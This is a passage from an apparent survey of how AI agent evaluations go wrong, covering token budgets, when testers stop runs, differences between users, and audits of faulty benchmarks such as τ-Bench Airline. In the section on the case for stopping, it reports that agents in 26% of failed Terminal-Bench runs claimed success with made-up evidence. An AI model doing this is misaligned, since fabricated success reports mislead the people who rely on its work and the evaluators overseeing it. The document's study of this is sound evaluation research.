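| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | No, for all six models |
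| SWE-bench Pro (software repair) | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | Varied between models |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | The two oldest models flattened first |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | For most models, beyond the usual budget |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 on its own scale | Yes, for all six, within the usual budget |
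| Capture-the-flag (short hacking tasks) | 71 | – | 50 million | – | No, for all ten models |
| The Last Ones (a simulated network attack) | 1 | – | 100 million | – | For two of five models |

The averages hide large differences between models. The FrontierMath gain, for example, is 11.7 ± 11.0 points and rests on only 12 tasks.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a larger gain on software tasks. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Pro by about 25%, though AISI does not specify whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. The two results are compatible because McFadyen and colleagues measured the gain from the top of the usual range, 7.3 million tokens for Terminal-Bench and 16 million for SWE-bench Pro, and most of the improvement had already happened by then. An evaluator who stops at 1 million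 tokens would miss that improvement.

AISI raised the token limit on cyber tasks from 10 million to 50 million and found that agents solved about 8% of the tasks only with more than 10 million tokens. This figure, also widely repeated, comes from *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 article about AISI's work with the security company Irregular. In a suite of 71 tasks, 8% would be about six. AISI cautions that it had enough runs to show the trend but too few to estimate success rates precisely.

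AISI also claims that newer models benefit more from extra tokens, but the paper supports this for only some suites. McFadyen and colleagues measured how steeply each model's score rose once the model had begun to solve tasks, and compared that slope with the model's release date. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if every newer model had a steeper slope than every older one, was 0.94 for capture-the-flag tasks and 0.60 for both FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench. It was 0.20 for SWE-bench Pro and close to zero for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. Most of these correlations involve only six models. AISI notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

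Where newer models do gain more, a tight limit removes a larger share of their successes. The value of e then differs between the models, and the limit makes the newer model's improvement look smaller than it is.

AISI found that agents need more tokens for tasks that take a skilled person longer, so a fixed budget runs out on the longest tasks first. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI also estimates the length of cyber task, measured by how long a human would take, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the leading models, this estimate rises from roughly two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million.

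### From a token cap to a person's patience

Researchers set a token cap before they see any output and apply it to every run of a task, whereas a tester watches a clock and a screen and can stop one run while letting another continue. If an agent first solves a task after 12 million tokens, anyone who stopped it at 10 million would have lost that success. How many successes a tester loses overall depends on which runs she stops.

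McFadyen and colleagues estimate that Terminal-Bench's public time limits, which range from ten minutes to 3.3 hours, correspond to about 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens. A tester who stops a run after ten minutes is therefore near 1 million tokens, where AISI found that results could still improve a lot with a larger budget. After three hours, the tester has seen most of what this setup will produce within 10 million tokens. This conversion is rough and would differ for other tasks and for faster or slower models.

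The same data suggest that a generous token limit on Terminal-Bench cuts off few runs just before they would have succeeded. When agents received feedback, about 1.2% of runs first succeeded between 7.3 million and 10 million tokens, and 13.2% used all 10 million without success. At least 14.4% were therefore still going at 7.3 million, and at most one in twelve of those succeeded in the next 2.7 million tokens. The runs that used all 10 million might still have done better with 50 million.

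Collections of failed runs can contain many censored ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 published failures of multi-agent systems. In one part of the collection, the harness ended nearly half of the runs before any agent did.

Some runs that look finished have only frozen. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), OpenAI's Codex played games that could last many hours, and its process sometimes crashed or stayed open without visible progress. The researchers' software restarted it after a crash or more than 30 minutes of inactivity, up to ten times per game. The software kept the agent's files and the state of the game, because ending the run at every interruption would have lost a lot of progress. As with the crash in the App Store trial, an inattentive tester could have recorded an interruption as a failure. Restarts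 can also make an agent look more capable than it is. Each one began a new conversation with a prompt to reconstruct the situation, which may have helped the agent abandon a bad line of thought.

### Whether a doomed run looks doomed

Selective stopping would do little harm if testers could tell which runs were going to fail. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,794 Terminal-Bench runs by seven models, most of them from 2025, in three scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted notes on where each run went wrong, and two people then checked the full log and decided every label.

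Of the 610 successful runs, 71% recovered from at least one error. Visible signs of an error, such as an error message, appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. By these figures, about 35% of runs with a visible error succeeded, compared with 34% of all runs. A visible error alone was therefore almost useless as a reason to stop, and a tester who stopped every run at the first one would have lost 74% of the successes.

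The agent's response was more informative. In 92% of the successful runs, the agent reacted to at least one error signal while recovery was still possible, compared with 37% of the failed runs. Successful recoveries were shorter, with a median of five steps compared with 12 for failed attempts. Zhao and colleagues suggest capping the effort an agent spends on recovery. However, a cap at the five-step median would be too strict, because about half of the successful recoveries took at least that long.

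These patterns look clearer in hindsight than they would to someone watching the run. The annotators had the whole log, and "unrecoverable" means only that they saw no recovery afterwards. To test detection during a run, Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening parts of 600 runs without the outcomes. When it judged that a run was already unrecoverable, it was right 82% of the time, but it caught at most 28.8% of such cases. It wrongly judged the early parts of successful runs unrecoverable only 2–3% of the time. They did not test how well people would do.

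Their sample also excludes some censored runs. The researchers left out 1,197 of the 5,040 planned runs, which ended abnormally or never finished, mostly because of the infrastructure or harness. They kept only 89 of the 240 tasks, chosen because the runs from all the systems were almost complete.

Language models that read logs also tend to see failure in successful runs. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the mistake in a run. Given ten successful runs, one of the two newest models marked a mistake in eight and the other in all ten. The researchers also restarted agents from intermediate points of failed software-repair runs to estimate the chance of success from each point. That chance did not fall at 66% of the steps that the model judges had marked as the mistake. Restarting a stopped run from its last saved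 state would be the most direct test of whether a tester had stopped it too soon.

Repetition is a better sign that a run will fail than a single error is, at least on hard tasks. In the *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), agents try to get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links, and some get stuck in loops, returning to the same pages. On easy tasks, Gemini 3 Pro looped 13% of the time and recovered in 62% of those cases. On hard tasks, the best recovery rate was 12%, for Claude Opus 4.5, and most models almost never recovered. A tester who stops looping agents would therefore cut off many runs that would have succeeded on easy tasks, but few on hard ones.

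#### Programs that stop runs

Researchers have also built programs to end hopeless runs early and measured how many good runs these programs end by mistake. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five models in four settings, including a puzzle game and software repair. They then replayed each run one turn at a time and asked the same model whether the task was still possible. Stopping at the first answer of "impossible" would have saved 28–64% of the tokens used in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

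The models wrongly answered "impossible" at 2.2–6.6% of the turns they judged in successful runs. The share of successful runs lost can be higher, because a model can make this mistake at every turn. More often, the models wrongly predicted success. In failing runs that had already used 60% of their budget, they still did so more than 70% of the time.

*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lets the user decide in advance what share of would-be successes to risk stopping. With a target of 90%, the program is designed to let nine in ten of the runs that would succeed continue to the end, which corresponds to an e of 0.10. It can predict failure from the model's internal activity much earlier than methods that rely on visible behaviour, which is all a tester at a screen has. *ESPO* (2026) used automatic stopping while training a model, and on average cut off 2.7% of runs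 that could have reached a correct answer.

These losses are modest, but the programs apply a fixed signal to every run. A tester who is tired or late for a meeting might lose more.

### The case for stopping

Longer runs bring diminishing returns. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate on cyber tasks by about the same amount, so each further gain costs twice as much as the one before. The average run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, but a full evaluation needs many tasks and several runs of each. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. It falls at first as the budget grows, then rises when the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong.

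In Zhao and colleagues' data, only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after the point where the annotators judged recovery impossible. In another 24%, the agent kept repairing the wrong problem, typically for 21 more steps, and these runs accounted for 39% of all the wasted steps.

Waiting longer can also produce false passes. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success with made-up evidence, and 84% of these fabrications began at or after the point where the annotators judged the run lost. A tester who lets a lost run continue and then trusts the agent's final message may record the run as a pass, which increases h.

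An agent can also reach a good answer and then replace it with a worse one. McFadyen and colleagues gave each run credit for its best submission. When they counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most suites, with the largest drop on HealthBench.

A tester who already knows the answer can also help the agent by saying "wrong, try again" and ending the run at the first correct answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when agents learned whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 points when they did not. Most users could not give this help because they wouldn't know the answer.

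Users also have limited patience, so a cutoff that matches the intended use is reasonable as long as the tester reports it with the score.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting success as a function of the budget. For any budget t, the calculation is:

success by t = (runs that first succeeded at or before t) ÷ (all runs)

In the 20-run example, the tester stopped no runs in the first 30 minutes, and six succeeded in that time. She can report a 30% success rate within 30 minutes without assuming anything about the six runs she stopped later. After that, she can give only a range, which widens to 45–75% by the end. Customers can use the result for the time they would wait, which is an exact figure for these runs at half an hour and a range showing how much is unknown at three hours.

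Many published scores come without the information needed to plot even one point on such a curve. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that report results on their seven suites, including papers, leaderboards and developers' announcements. Of these, 69% gave no token limit, 77% gave no time limit and 93% gave no limit on the number of turns. Results from hand-run trials also lack this information unless the tester notes when each run ended and who or what ended it.

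## Experiments in which the person using the system varies

Researchers can find out how much of a result comes from the person by keeping the agent and the tasks fixed and changing who uses the system. The users in these experiments, such as customers and programmers, are not testers, but they do much of what a tester does during a run. They word the request, answer the agent's questions, correct it and decide when to stop. If the score changes a lot with the user, it could also change a lot with the tester.

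### One agent and many customers

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, replaced the language model that normally plays the customer in τ-Bench with real people. GPT-4o was always the customer-service agent, and the benchmark's program graded every conversation. The researchers chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, and recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. Each participant did four tasks. For each one, they read what the customer wanted, then chatted with the agent until they ended the conversation.

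The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with American participants. The rate was 50.6% with White participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English. This gap remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It reached 19 percentage points among participants aged 55 and over, although one of the two groups had only 22 people in that age range. Differences between countries were smaller and not significant.

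The agent, tasks and grader were the same for everyone, so the 11-point gap depends on who was typing. A pass rate that changes with the person can be evidence about the model as well as a sign of tester error. If GPT-4o handles one dialect less well than another, people who write in that dialect can score lower without making more mistakes, and a tester who speaks only Standard American English would never discover the weakness.

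Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, matched for difficulty, and assigned each failure to a source.

| Source of the failure | Real customers | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 24.5% | 48.9% |
| User | 62.2% | 40.0% |
| Both | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Other | 2.2% | 8.9% |

With real customers, the user alone caused 28 of the 45 failures. The sample is small (the 95% confidence interval for that share is about 48% to 75%), and the researchers labelled the failures themselves. If the same share applied to failures in all the American conversations, users' mistakes would have caused about 34 failures per 100 conversations. Counting these as successes would raise the success rate from 45% to 79%, which implies that users turned 43% of would-be successes into failures, compared with only 25% for the hasty tester in the earlier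 example. The 43% estimate is probably too high, because some of those conversations would have failed anyway.

Role-playing probably adds mistakes. A participant playing a customer can forget which item she was told to return, and the grader will still compare the result with an answer key for the original instructions. Real customers can be vague or impatient, but they are less likely to be wrong about what they want. Some of the failures in the table may therefore come from participants' mistakes that would be rarer in a real shop.

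### Simulated customers as stand-ins for people

In a larger comparison, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people work through all 165 retail and airline tasks in τ-Bench, with three conversations per task and GPT-5.2 as the agent. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, reaching as high as 77.8%.

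The simulated customers were easier to serve. The GPT-4o customers were polite in 49.0% of their messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% of their messages were short, compared with 29.0% for people. Simulators also tended to volunteer names, email addresses and order numbers at the start, and they were less likely to accuse the agent of anything when a conversation went badly. Zhou and colleagues argue that these habits inflate the agent's score. Their argument is plausible, but they did not vary the habits one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the 14-point gap.

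Instructing a simulator to behave more like a person does not always make it do so. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks with a new prompt based on their findings. Some of its habits became more like those of real customers, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index. Seshadri and colleagues had more success with prompts that limited politeness, which narrowed the gap for some of the groups the simulator had represented worst.

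Four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation produced lower success rates than human users did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to trouble following the role-playing instructions rather than to greater realism. Like careless testers, these simulators made mistakes that an evaluator would have blamed on the agent.

Even competent simulators differ. Seshadri and colleagues ran all 115 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both rates had standard deviations above three points over three runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

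Comparing these figures with the much lower 45.2% for American participants is misleading, because the participants worked on the 18 tasks that the researchers had chosen so that the agent's success rate with a simulated customer averaged 50%. On comparable tasks, the gap between simulated and real customers was only about five points.

That average gap is small because larger differences in opposite directions partly cancel out. With Americans, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of conversations on the hardest tasks, where it had failed all five simulated runs, and in 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five. Part of this pattern may come from how the researchers sorted the tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so its true success rate on some of the hardest tasks was probably above zero.

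Zhou and colleagues found that simulators mostly inflated scores, while Seshadri and colleagues found errors in both directions. The choice of tasks may explain much of this difference. Seshadri and colleagues gave each level of difficulty equal weight, whereas the full benchmark has more tasks that agents usually complete with a simulated customer, and inflation is more likely on those tasks. The studies also used different agents, so this explanation is only a guess.

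#### Customers who disagree with the grader

After each conversation, the participants in Zhou and colleagues' study said whether the agent had completed the task. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark had scored as failures to be successful, and 33% of the scored successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Since the agent's official success rate was 63.6%, these shares imply that the participants and the benchmark disagreed about nearly half of all the conversations. The disagreements mostly cancel out, so the overall success rate by the participants' judgement would be about 68%, close to the official figure.

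Both the program and the customer can misjudge a run. The program can reject a valid alternative solution, and some of the benchmark's tasks are faulty. The program also doesn't distinguish between completing a request and correctly refusing one that breaks the shop's policy. But a customer can't see the database, so she may leave satisfied after the agent has changed the wrong order. A tester who judges a run from the conversation alone can miss the same error.

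### Simulated experts and beginners

In a study with real people, it is hard to separate users' skill from their other traits. Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026) therefore used simulated users in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* and varied only their expertise. GPT-4.1 played an expert and a non-expert customer, with the same task instructions but a different description of the person. It also judged which of each task's subgoals the agent had achieved. The tasks came from τ²-bench and from ToolSandbox, a set of everyday jobs such as sending messages and setting reminders.

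The table gives the results on easy airline tasks, each run 20 times. Every score has a maximum of 1. The early-progress score uses the agent's best run on each task and is higher when the agent achieves its subgoals in fewer conversation turns.

| Agent | Average progress (expert / non-expert) | Tasks solved at least once (expert / non-expert) | Early-progress score (expert / non-expert) |
|---|---|---|---|
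| GPT-4.1 | 0.95 / 0.82 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 / 0.86 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 / 0.61 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.85 / 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 0.92 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 0.88 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.87 / 0.49 | 1.00 / 0.60 | 0.97 / 0.67 |
| Mistral Large | 0.65 / 0.53 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.79 |

Average progress is a better guide than the best of 20 runs to what a user will get, because a person with a job to do usually makes one or two attempts. On average, four of the six agents made less progress with the non-expert than with the expert, GPT-5 did equally well with both, and GPT-4o did slightly better with the non-expert. Five of the six solved the same share of tasks at least once with either user, so an evaluator who reported only the best run could conclude that expertise hardly matters.

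Every agent made slower progress with the non-expert. In its best runs, GPT-4.1 achieved on average 80% of a task's subgoals per turn with the expert and 50% with the non-expert. A tester who stopped both users after the same few turns would therefore cut off more of the non-expert's conversations that would have succeeded.

The agents' ranking also changed with the user. Mistral Nemo had a higher early-progress score than GPT-4o-mini with the expert (0.97 against 0.85) but a lower one with the non-expert (0.67 against 0.73). On ToolSandbox, GPT-4o-mini solved more tasks at least once with the expert, and Mistral Nemo solved more with the non-expert. These reversals rest on little data. The airline results in the table appear to come from only about five tasks, because every share of solved tasks is a multiple of 0.2, and the ToolSandbox reversal depends on two or three tasks out of 37.

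No real beginners took part in the experiment. GPT-4.1's simulation of an inexperienced customer may be inaccurate in the ways that Zhou and colleagues describe, and the gap could be larger or smaller with real people. Still, the experiment shows that the same agents can respond quite differently when the same request is presented in a different way.

### Experience with the tool

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR studied 16 programmers doing their own work. The programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent. On average, they took 19% longer on the tasks where they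 could use AI.

One possible explanation is that the programmers were not yet good at using the tools. All of them had some experience with AI, but only 44% had used Cursor before. The experiment cannot test this explanation directly because it randomized access to AI, not skill in using it. Becker and colleagues instead compared programmers who already differed in experience, which is weaker evidence.

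METR found little sign that inexperience with Cursor caused the slowdown. Programmers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as those who had not. Excluding up to the first eight AI-assisted tasks each person completed made no clear difference either. METR trained the programmers at the start and gave them feedback during the trial, and its researchers thought the programmers used Cursor about as well as the researchers did.

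The exception was the group with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, a single programmer who appeared to work about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second programmer told METR that he had misreported his history and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed him down, and adding his tasks to the group changed its estimated speedup from about 25% to about zero. Becker and colleagues still consider it plausible that much more experience would help, but a group of two is too small to show whether it does.

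The programmers also misjudged their own results, in the tool's favour. They expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had reduced it by 20%. Honest, experienced people can therefore misjudge whether a tool helped, which is a reason for caution about hand-run trials that rely mainly on the tester's impression. Screen recordings helped to check what people did. Of 54 recordings of tasks where AI was forbidden, three showed someone using it, and at least one of these uses seemed accidental.

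#### The people who left the experiment

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning programmers (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase).

The intervals overlap almost entirely, so the returning programmers' better result is weak evidence that practice helped. The change from the first trial is no stronger evidence of learning, because the tools had improved, only ten of the original 16 programmers returned, and METR had reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

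The larger problem was that some programmers and tasks were missing from the trial. More programmers than before refused to take part, because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30–50% said they had withheld some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. Even if tasks are randomised correctly, a trial can misrepresent users if the most enthusiastic ones stay away. Another problem was that some participants started to run several agents at once, which made the time spent on one task hard to measure. METR thinks that the true benefit is probably larger than its estimate and describes the data as only very weak evidence of the benefit's size.

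### Beginners in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners with practical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them all four hours of training in using language models. They then randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without human guidance in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from. The participants asked a chatbot questions and did the work by hand, so the trial tested chat assistance, not agents.

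Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. This difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759), but with so few successes, the trial could also easily have missed a real effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates is 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both a serious disadvantage and a large benefit from using the models.

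People with access to the models varied widely in how much they used them, from almost no tokens to 1.4 million over the whole trial, and 40% never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues report testing for a link between heavier use and success on only one task. They found no significant relationship for either the number of tokens or the number of images. A relationship is still possible, because the estimated odds ratio for tokens was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, and people who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide any benefit.

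The transcripts suggest that useful information could be lost on either side of the conversation. Participants got step-by-step instructions for some work, but on one task the models often gave incorrect answers. A specialist might have noticed the mistakes and asked again. Hong and colleagues point out that beginners may not know enough to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, or to decide what to ask next. In such a case the model makes the error, but whether the user corrects it depends on their experience.

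Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for why strong benchmark scores did not lead to more completed work. Benchmarks may overstate how useful a model is to a beginner, since experts write the questions in technical language. Or the participants may have failed to draw out some of the model's abilities that a better-trained beginner could have used. The researchers think both may be true and say that separating the two explanations is a challenge for future studies. Their trial could not separate them because every participant with a model was a beginner with the same short training.

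### Whether the user belongs in the measurement

Evaluators who want to know what a model can do have good reason to treat an unskilled user's mistakes as noise. Those mistakes can hide an ability the model already has, which someone else may soon find with a better prompt. This matters most when the ability is dangerous. A safety evaluation has to consider the most capable person who might misuse the model, and an average over beginners would understate the risk. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Becker and colleagues say that better prompting, better scaffolds or more computation might have produced a speedup with the models they tested.

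A score that depends on the user also becomes outdated as people learn, and it is hard to compare across studies because one group of 16 programmers or 40 customers may differ greatly from the next.

One reason to include the user in an evaluation is that many agents exist to deal with people. Real customers leave out order numbers, change their minds and get annoyed. Chong and colleagues argue that good agents, unlike poor ones, ask clarifying questions when information is missing. A test with a perfectly clear user would not show this difference. Seshadri and colleagues add that tuning an agent to simulated customers may be unfair, because the agent may fail disproportionately for people whose way of speaking the simulator does not represent.

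On this view, calling the failures "user error" places too little responsibility on the developer. Suppose an airline's agent cancels the wrong booking because a customer gave an ambiguous date. The customer could have been clearer, but the agent could also have asked which date they meant, and the airline can change its agent far more easily than it can change how customers phrase their requests.

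Much of the disagreement is about whether a better agent could have prevented the failure. If so, the user's behaviour was part of the challenge, even in a test of capability. For example, an agent can ask for a missing order number or report that it lacks permission to open a file. But no agent can prevent a tester from writing a correct result in the wrong row of a spreadsheet, or a participant from misreading the role she was paid to play, so those mistakes are noise under either view. In cases between these extremes, evaluators have to decide how much help the user should be expected to give the agent.

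#### The best tester and the typical user

The choice can determine which model looks better. Suppose that model A succeeds 90% of the time with expert users and 40% with everyone else, while model B succeeds 80% and 60% of the time. If experts make up a tenth of users, the expected success rates are:

A: 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 40% = 45%

B: 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 60% = 62%

A scores 10 points higher than B with the best testers, but 17 points lower with typical users. Both results are correct. Someone who wants to know what a skilled person could achieve should look at the 90%, and a company that plans to give the model to all its customers should look at the 62%. With these numbers, A is the better choice for a company only if more than two-thirds of its users are experts.

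A score for typical users requires a sample that resembles the people who will use the system. Such a sample can easily lose some of those people, as METR's second trial shows. Paid participants who play customers may also be more patient or less careful than people with a real complaint.

Luck can inflate the best tester's score. If 20 equally skilled testers each run ten tasks with a model that succeeds 60% of the time, there is about a 61% chance that at least one will record nine or ten successes. An evaluator who reports the highest score would mistake that tester's luck for skill and overrate the model. Giving the top scorer a new set of tasks would correct this, because only skill should carry over.

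A trial with a single tester gives neither score, unless independent evidence shows how that person compares with others. Ho's copying job might have gone better with a specialist in browser agents and worse with someone who had never used one. To find out where a tester falls in that range, several people have to run the same model on the same tasks.

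## Audits that reopened recorded failures

An audit re-examines existing runs. Reviewers pick out suspicious failures, read the logs, decide whether each failure was valid, and correct the score. Unlike running the same tasks with several testers, which is expensive, an audit can fix published scores. The best-documented audits concern automated benchmarks, so they have uncovered more mistakes by task writers than by testers. The same procedure would work for a hand-run trial with a complete log.

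### How an audit proceeds

Auditors can use scores to decide which tasks to check. In their audit of τ-Bench Airline, Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks on which agents succeeded less than 5% of the time, and for tasks that stronger agents failed relatively often. Weaker agents should fail a task that is merely hard at least as often as stronger ones do. If the stronger agents do worse, the grading may be penalising something that good agents do.

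Reviewers also need a rule for what counts as an invalid failure, or they may excuse any run that looks unlucky. Kirgis and colleagues used this one:

1. Check that the benchmark recorded a failure. If it recorded a pass, stop.
2. Check whether the agent obeyed the written policy. If it clearly broke a rule, the failure stands.
3. Check whether the agent reasonably did what the customer asked. If not, the failure stands.
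4. Look for a specific fault, such as an answer key that contradicts the policy or the database, or a request with more than one reasonable reading.
5. Call the failure invalid only if such a fault is the best explanation for it.

A similar rule would have overturned the verdict in the sales trial.

Reviewers can regrade a run if its log contains a correct answer, drop an impossible task, or exclude a failure caused by a setup mistake until someone repeats the run.

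### The audit of τ-Bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues audited the results of 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the benchmark's 50 tasks. Two language models read failed runs alongside the airline's policy and the answer key, and the researchers then checked each task themselves. They found faults in 25 tasks.

| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key conflicts with the policy | 9 | The key requires a cancellation that the policy forbids |
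| Ambiguous instructions | 8 | The customer does not want to "waste" a certificate, but nothing defines waste |
| Database or grading error | 8 | The tool for upgrading a cabin changes the price and nothing else |

All 25 faults belong to the benchmark's authors, not to the testers who ran the tasks as published.

The audit reports its effect in *pass^5*, the chance that an agent succeeds on all five of five attempts at a task. If an agent made n attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose five of the successes divided by the number of ways to choose five of the attempts:

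pass^5 for one task = C(c, 5) ÷ C(n, 5)

With exactly five attempts, a task scores 1 if every attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^5 of only 59% (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

Average pass^5 across the 13 models was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 that remained after the audit. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the original benchmark understated the agents' capability by about half.

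That conclusion is stronger than the figures allow, because the researchers dropped the faulty tasks instead of repairing them. The two averages imply that pass^5 on the dropped tasks, which made up half of the total, was 2 × 20.8% − 40.0% = 1.6%. The score nearly doubled because the audit removed tasks on which agents almost never succeeded five times in a row, not because the agents gained any successes.

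Removing tasks also changes how difficult the set is. If x is the pass^5 that the agents would reach on repaired versions of the 25 faulty tasks, their score on a repaired benchmark would be

½ × 40.0% + ½ × x

The score would be 40% only if the repaired tasks were exactly as hard as the others. It would be 20% if the agents failed all the repaired tasks and 70% if they always succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues have good evidence that the old score was invalid for half of the tasks, but only a new run on repaired tasks could show how much it understated the agents' capability.

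#### How often reviewers disagree

After finishing their audit, Kirgis and colleagues learned that a team from Amazon had already examined the same benchmark. The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, calling 20 faulty and 21 sound. Kirgis and colleagues alone objected to five others, and the Amazon team alone to four. Kirgis and colleagues recorded the same fault in two tasks, but the Amazon team flagged only one of them.

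The two teams agreed on 82% of the tasks, but they would have agreed on about half by chance, because each team flagged about half of the tasks. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.82 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.64, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The teams disagreed on nine of the 50 tasks, and in each case one team must have been wrong. At least nine of their 100 combined judgments, or 9%, were therefore wrong, and more were if both teams sometimes made the same mistake.

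These people were judging whether a task was fair, not whether an agent's output was correct. Figures for how often two people disagree about the same agent's output are scarce. Agreement could well be higher when people compare a number with an answer key, and lower when they judge a research manuscript. The τ-Bench figure is a reason not to rely on a single reader, but it doesn't measure how often testers misread output.

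The language models flagged more tasks as faulty than the researchers did. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 12 that the researchers considered sound, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including nine. Of the 25 tasks the researchers considered faulty, GPT-5 missed two and Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed one. An evaluator who relied on GPT-5 alone would have dropped 70% of the benchmark. The models helped narrow the search, but a person still had to decide which tasks were faulty.

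### Faults in the setup

The same model can get different scores on the same tasks, which audits of the tasks cannot explain. Epoch AI looked for the causes in the choices evaluators make when they run a benchmark. It found that the scaffold and the *provider*, the company whose servers run the model, had the largest effects.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Changing the prompt and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, had much less effect on scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss had average scores of 74% to 80% there, and Epoch AI could not distinguish these differences from chance.

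The choice of provider produced wider gaps. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, which reproduces Epoch AI's charts, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA-Diamond with some providers and below 40% with others. Epoch AI counts server errors as wrong answers, a harsh rule that gives the weaker providers their lowest scores. If the model can score 80%, a tester who used one of the providers below 40% and kept that rule would have lost about half or more of the would-be successes (e ≥ 0.5), compared with a quarter for the hasty tester in the earlier example.

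Responsibility for such a gap is divided. The provider caused the rejected and truncated replies, but the tester chose the provider, and a tester who counts a server's error message as a wrong answer has misread the output. Choosing a scaffold is different, because no scaffold is correct for every purpose. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and the leading commercial products for measuring what the best systems can do. The choice is a mistake only if the tester uses one kind of scaffold to support a claim that calls for the other.

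Provider faults affected newer models more than established ones. Independent evaluators want to publish results as soon as a model is released, when its servers are least reliable, so early scores may understate what new models can do.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports similar faults on a larger scale. The researchers ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. They then used language models to help search the logs from four of the benchmarks. The table combines some of their findings with cases from Epoch AI and The Decoder.

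| What went wrong | Effect | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
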